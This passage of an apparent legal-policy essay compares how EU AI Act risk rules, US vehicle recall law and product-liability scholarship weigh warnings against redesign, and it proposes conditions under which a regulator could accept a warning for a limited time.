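The EU's AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9(5), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the provider must then mitigate and control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information, and sometimes training, to the organisations that deploy the system.

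A provider could argue under Article 9 that a redesign costs too much, even though "technically feasible" leaves out cost and so sounds stricter than comment l's "reasonably". The article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information. The provider has to make the argument itself, since its technical documentation must show that the system complies.

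Article 9 also requires providers to test a system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. One purpose of the testing is to identify the best risk controls. A regulator could take that to include checking whether people respond to a warning, but the article doesn't mention users' behaviour.

Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) says a provider must enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the bias itself and not just require awareness of it. In the two-week trial of chatbot safety labels, greater awareness did not necessarily change what users did. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard the system's output or stop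 the system.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the AI Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard published so far, on quality management.

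The act's high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Adding a notice would probably not count as a significant change, but a redesign might, and the maker would then have to meet every high-risk requirement. For products already in use, the act could therefore make a warning more attractive than a redesign, even though Article 9(5) puts design changes before warnings.

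Many of the products in the earlier sections fall outside these rules. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle laws, and a general chatbot or coding agent isn't high-risk just because people may trust it too much.

A narrower rule in the same regulation comes closer to requiring proof that safeguards work. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble treats preventive measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples include refusal training, output filters and limits on use, but not warnings to the user. This makes sense because the user is often the person trying to cause the harm.

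### Vehicle recalls: the maker picks the remedy

US recall law has few rules about what kind of fix a carmaker should choose. Under section 30120 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the maker of a defective car may repair it, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. The section doesn't rank a redesign above a warning, define an adequate repair or require anyone to show that a better repair was impossible.

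If the maker doesn't repair the car adequately within a reasonable time, it owes the owner a replacement or a refund. Any interested person can ask the Secretary of Transportation for a hearing on whether the maker has met its duties, but the Secretary decides whether to hold one. If the Secretary finds that the maker has not met its duties, the Secretary must order it to take specific action.

In practice, NHTSA has left the choice of remedy largely to makers. *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reports that agency staff generally did not question a remedy unless they had reason to think it inadequate. The auditors examined 94 of the 1,384 passenger-vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2016 and estimated that about a tenth of all the recall files lacked legally required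 documents on the remedy. Makers had to send progress reports for 18 months, but these covered the number of vehicles inspected and fixed, and the agency did not verify the completion rates.

Recall reports could include data on drivers, which NHTSA needs to judge whether a reminder is adequate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), one purpose of the reports is to inform NHTSA about the adequacy of corrective action. After the Autopilot recall, NHTSA requested data of this kind from Tesla, including mileage and warning counts.

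### The dispute over warnings

Legal scholars have disagreed for decades about how far a warning should protect a maker from liability. In *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994), law professor Howard Latin criticized comment j. He argued that people have too little time, attention and memory to read and act on every warning they meet, so even a well-written warning will fail to prevent many foreseeable injuries. In his view, a maker that could have prevented those injuries through design should not escape liability by warning about them.

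Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a broader case against mandated disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). Lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and hard to oppose, and each new requirement looks sensible by itself. But a single disclosure may be too long to absorb, and people face far too many of them. Their main targets were documents such as loan papers and medical consent forms. A one-line notice under a chatbot is hardly too long, but it still adds to the number of disclosures people face.

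Liability law can lead to more warnings. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of teaching materials, points out that warnings cost so little that leaving one out can seem negligent if including it would have prevented even a few injuries. A court considers the missing warning and the injured person, but not the attention that the extra warning would have taken from the other warnings.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi has produced much of the evidence on the other side. In a 1984 study, he and Charles O'Connor showed chemical plant workers a label for a substance that would replace the one they were using. The workers expected their job to become more dangerous if the label was for asbestos or TNT, and safer if it was for sodium bicarbonate (baking soda). They were evidently responding to what the label said, not just growing more fearful. Two years later, Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel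 Huber found that consumers who saw hazard information on bleach and drain opener were more likely to say they would take precautions.

Both studies measured what people believed or intended, not what they did. Viscusi also argues that warnings work by giving people information they lack. This argument gives little support to messages that repeat what users already know, such as a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

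Warnings can also be defended on grounds of consumer choice. In *Danger Is My Business*, Ausness (2014) argues that autonomy, consumer choice, cost and performance sometimes outweigh safety, and that people should be able to buy cheaper but less safe products. If the only alternative to a warning is to withdraw the product, rejecting the warning means that careful users lose something useful because others are careless. Comment l is largely consistent with this argument, because it allows an adequate warning when no reasonable redesign exists. The argument is weaker when the maker could fix the hazard cheaply and keep the product just as useful.

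*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (1997), a meta-analysis by Eli Cox, Michael Wogalter and colleagues, pooled the results of experiments that compared people who saw a product warning with people who did not. Warnings increased safe behaviour overall, so it is wrong to claim that people simply ignore them.

But the pooled experiments compared a warning with no warning, while comment l and Article 9(5) compare a warning with a safer design. If 40% of people use a product safely without a warning and 60% do with one, the warning cuts unsafe use by a third, from 60% to 40%. A redesign that cut it by 90% would bring it down to 6%, so relying on the warning instead would leave more than six times as much unsafe use. Viscusi's view that warnings help is therefore compatible with Latin's view that they are a bad reason to skip a redesign.

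The average is also little evidence of how long the effect lasts, since experiments of this kind tend to be short. It also obscures differences between the stages of people's response to a warning. In their 2004 meta-analyses of warning labels, Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main examined attention, comprehension, recall, judgement and compliance separately, and a regulator should do the same.

### Accepting a warning for a limited time

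A regulator may still have to accept a warning while a redesign is under way, or because nobody yet knows how to redesign the product. None of the four bodies of rules has a full procedure for accepting a warning on a trial basis, but several contain parts of one.

The Digital Omnibus comes closest to setting a procedure for deciding when a warning can replace a redesign. When the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, investigates a suspected breach of the AI Act, the company can offer commitments. The office can make them binding and close the case, but it must reject commitments that cannot ensure effective compliance. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading or incomplete information, or if the facts behind the decision change materially. A company that breaks a binding commitment risks a fine, plus penalty payments of up to 5% of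 its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

If a company commits to adding a warning and users then ignore it, the company has still kept its promise and could argue that no fact has changed. The regulator would be in a stronger position if its original decision had recorded what the warning was supposed to achieve. Such a decision could include five conditions, most of which have a precedent in the rules above.

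The maker should have to show that a redesign is infeasible, as it does under the AI Act and the FDA's approach, because it has the data. It cannot rule out every possible redesign, so it could list the alternatives it considered and give evidence against each. The regulator or an outside expert could then name one the maker missed, much as an injured person does in a product liability case. The maker should also have to state whether each alternative is impossible, too expensive or merely unpopular with customers.

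Both the FDA and the AI Act require makers to define success before they test. For a warning, the target should be based on what users do, measured by something other than the sensor that triggers the warning. Otherwise, drivers who only nudge the wheel to silence the warning would count as a success. The target should also limit how much the warning interferes with good decisions. A chatbot maker, for example, might have to show that users accept fewer wrong answers with the warning and nearly as many right ones.

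Article 9 already requires providers to consider data they collect once a system is on the market. A follow-up after months of use needs a comparison group and far more than 15 people. Suppose that users without a notice accept 50% of a chatbot's wrong answers, and the maker promises that a notice will cut this to 40%. If each person is tested on one wrong answer after six months, a trial needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users can manage that easily, while a small developer might need a regulator to accept pooled or less precise data.

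The closest precedent for putting an expiry date on a warning is the rule for recalled rental cars. If a recall remedy isn't available yet, a rental company may keep renting out an affected car only if the maker has specified a temporary alteration that eliminates the safety risk and the company has had it carried out. Once the remedy is available, the company has to stop renting the car until it has been fixed. The temporary measure therefore lasts until a remedy is available, which may never happen if nobody is working on one. A fixed date would put the burden on the maker to return with evidence. Without one, the regulator has to open a new case, and the warning stays in place however long that takes, as it has with Autopilot.

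If a warning fails, recall law provides a replacement or refund as a stronger fallback, but a regulator may hesitate to order either for two million cars over a reminder. A more moderate fallback, such as switching off a feature on roads it was not designed for, would be easier to carry out. The regulator should name the fallback when it accepts the warning, so that the maker knows what will happen if the warning fails and has a reason to start on a redesign early. The regulator should also monitor whether the fallback itself causes harm, such as the treatment delays that followed the hospital block on a drug combination.
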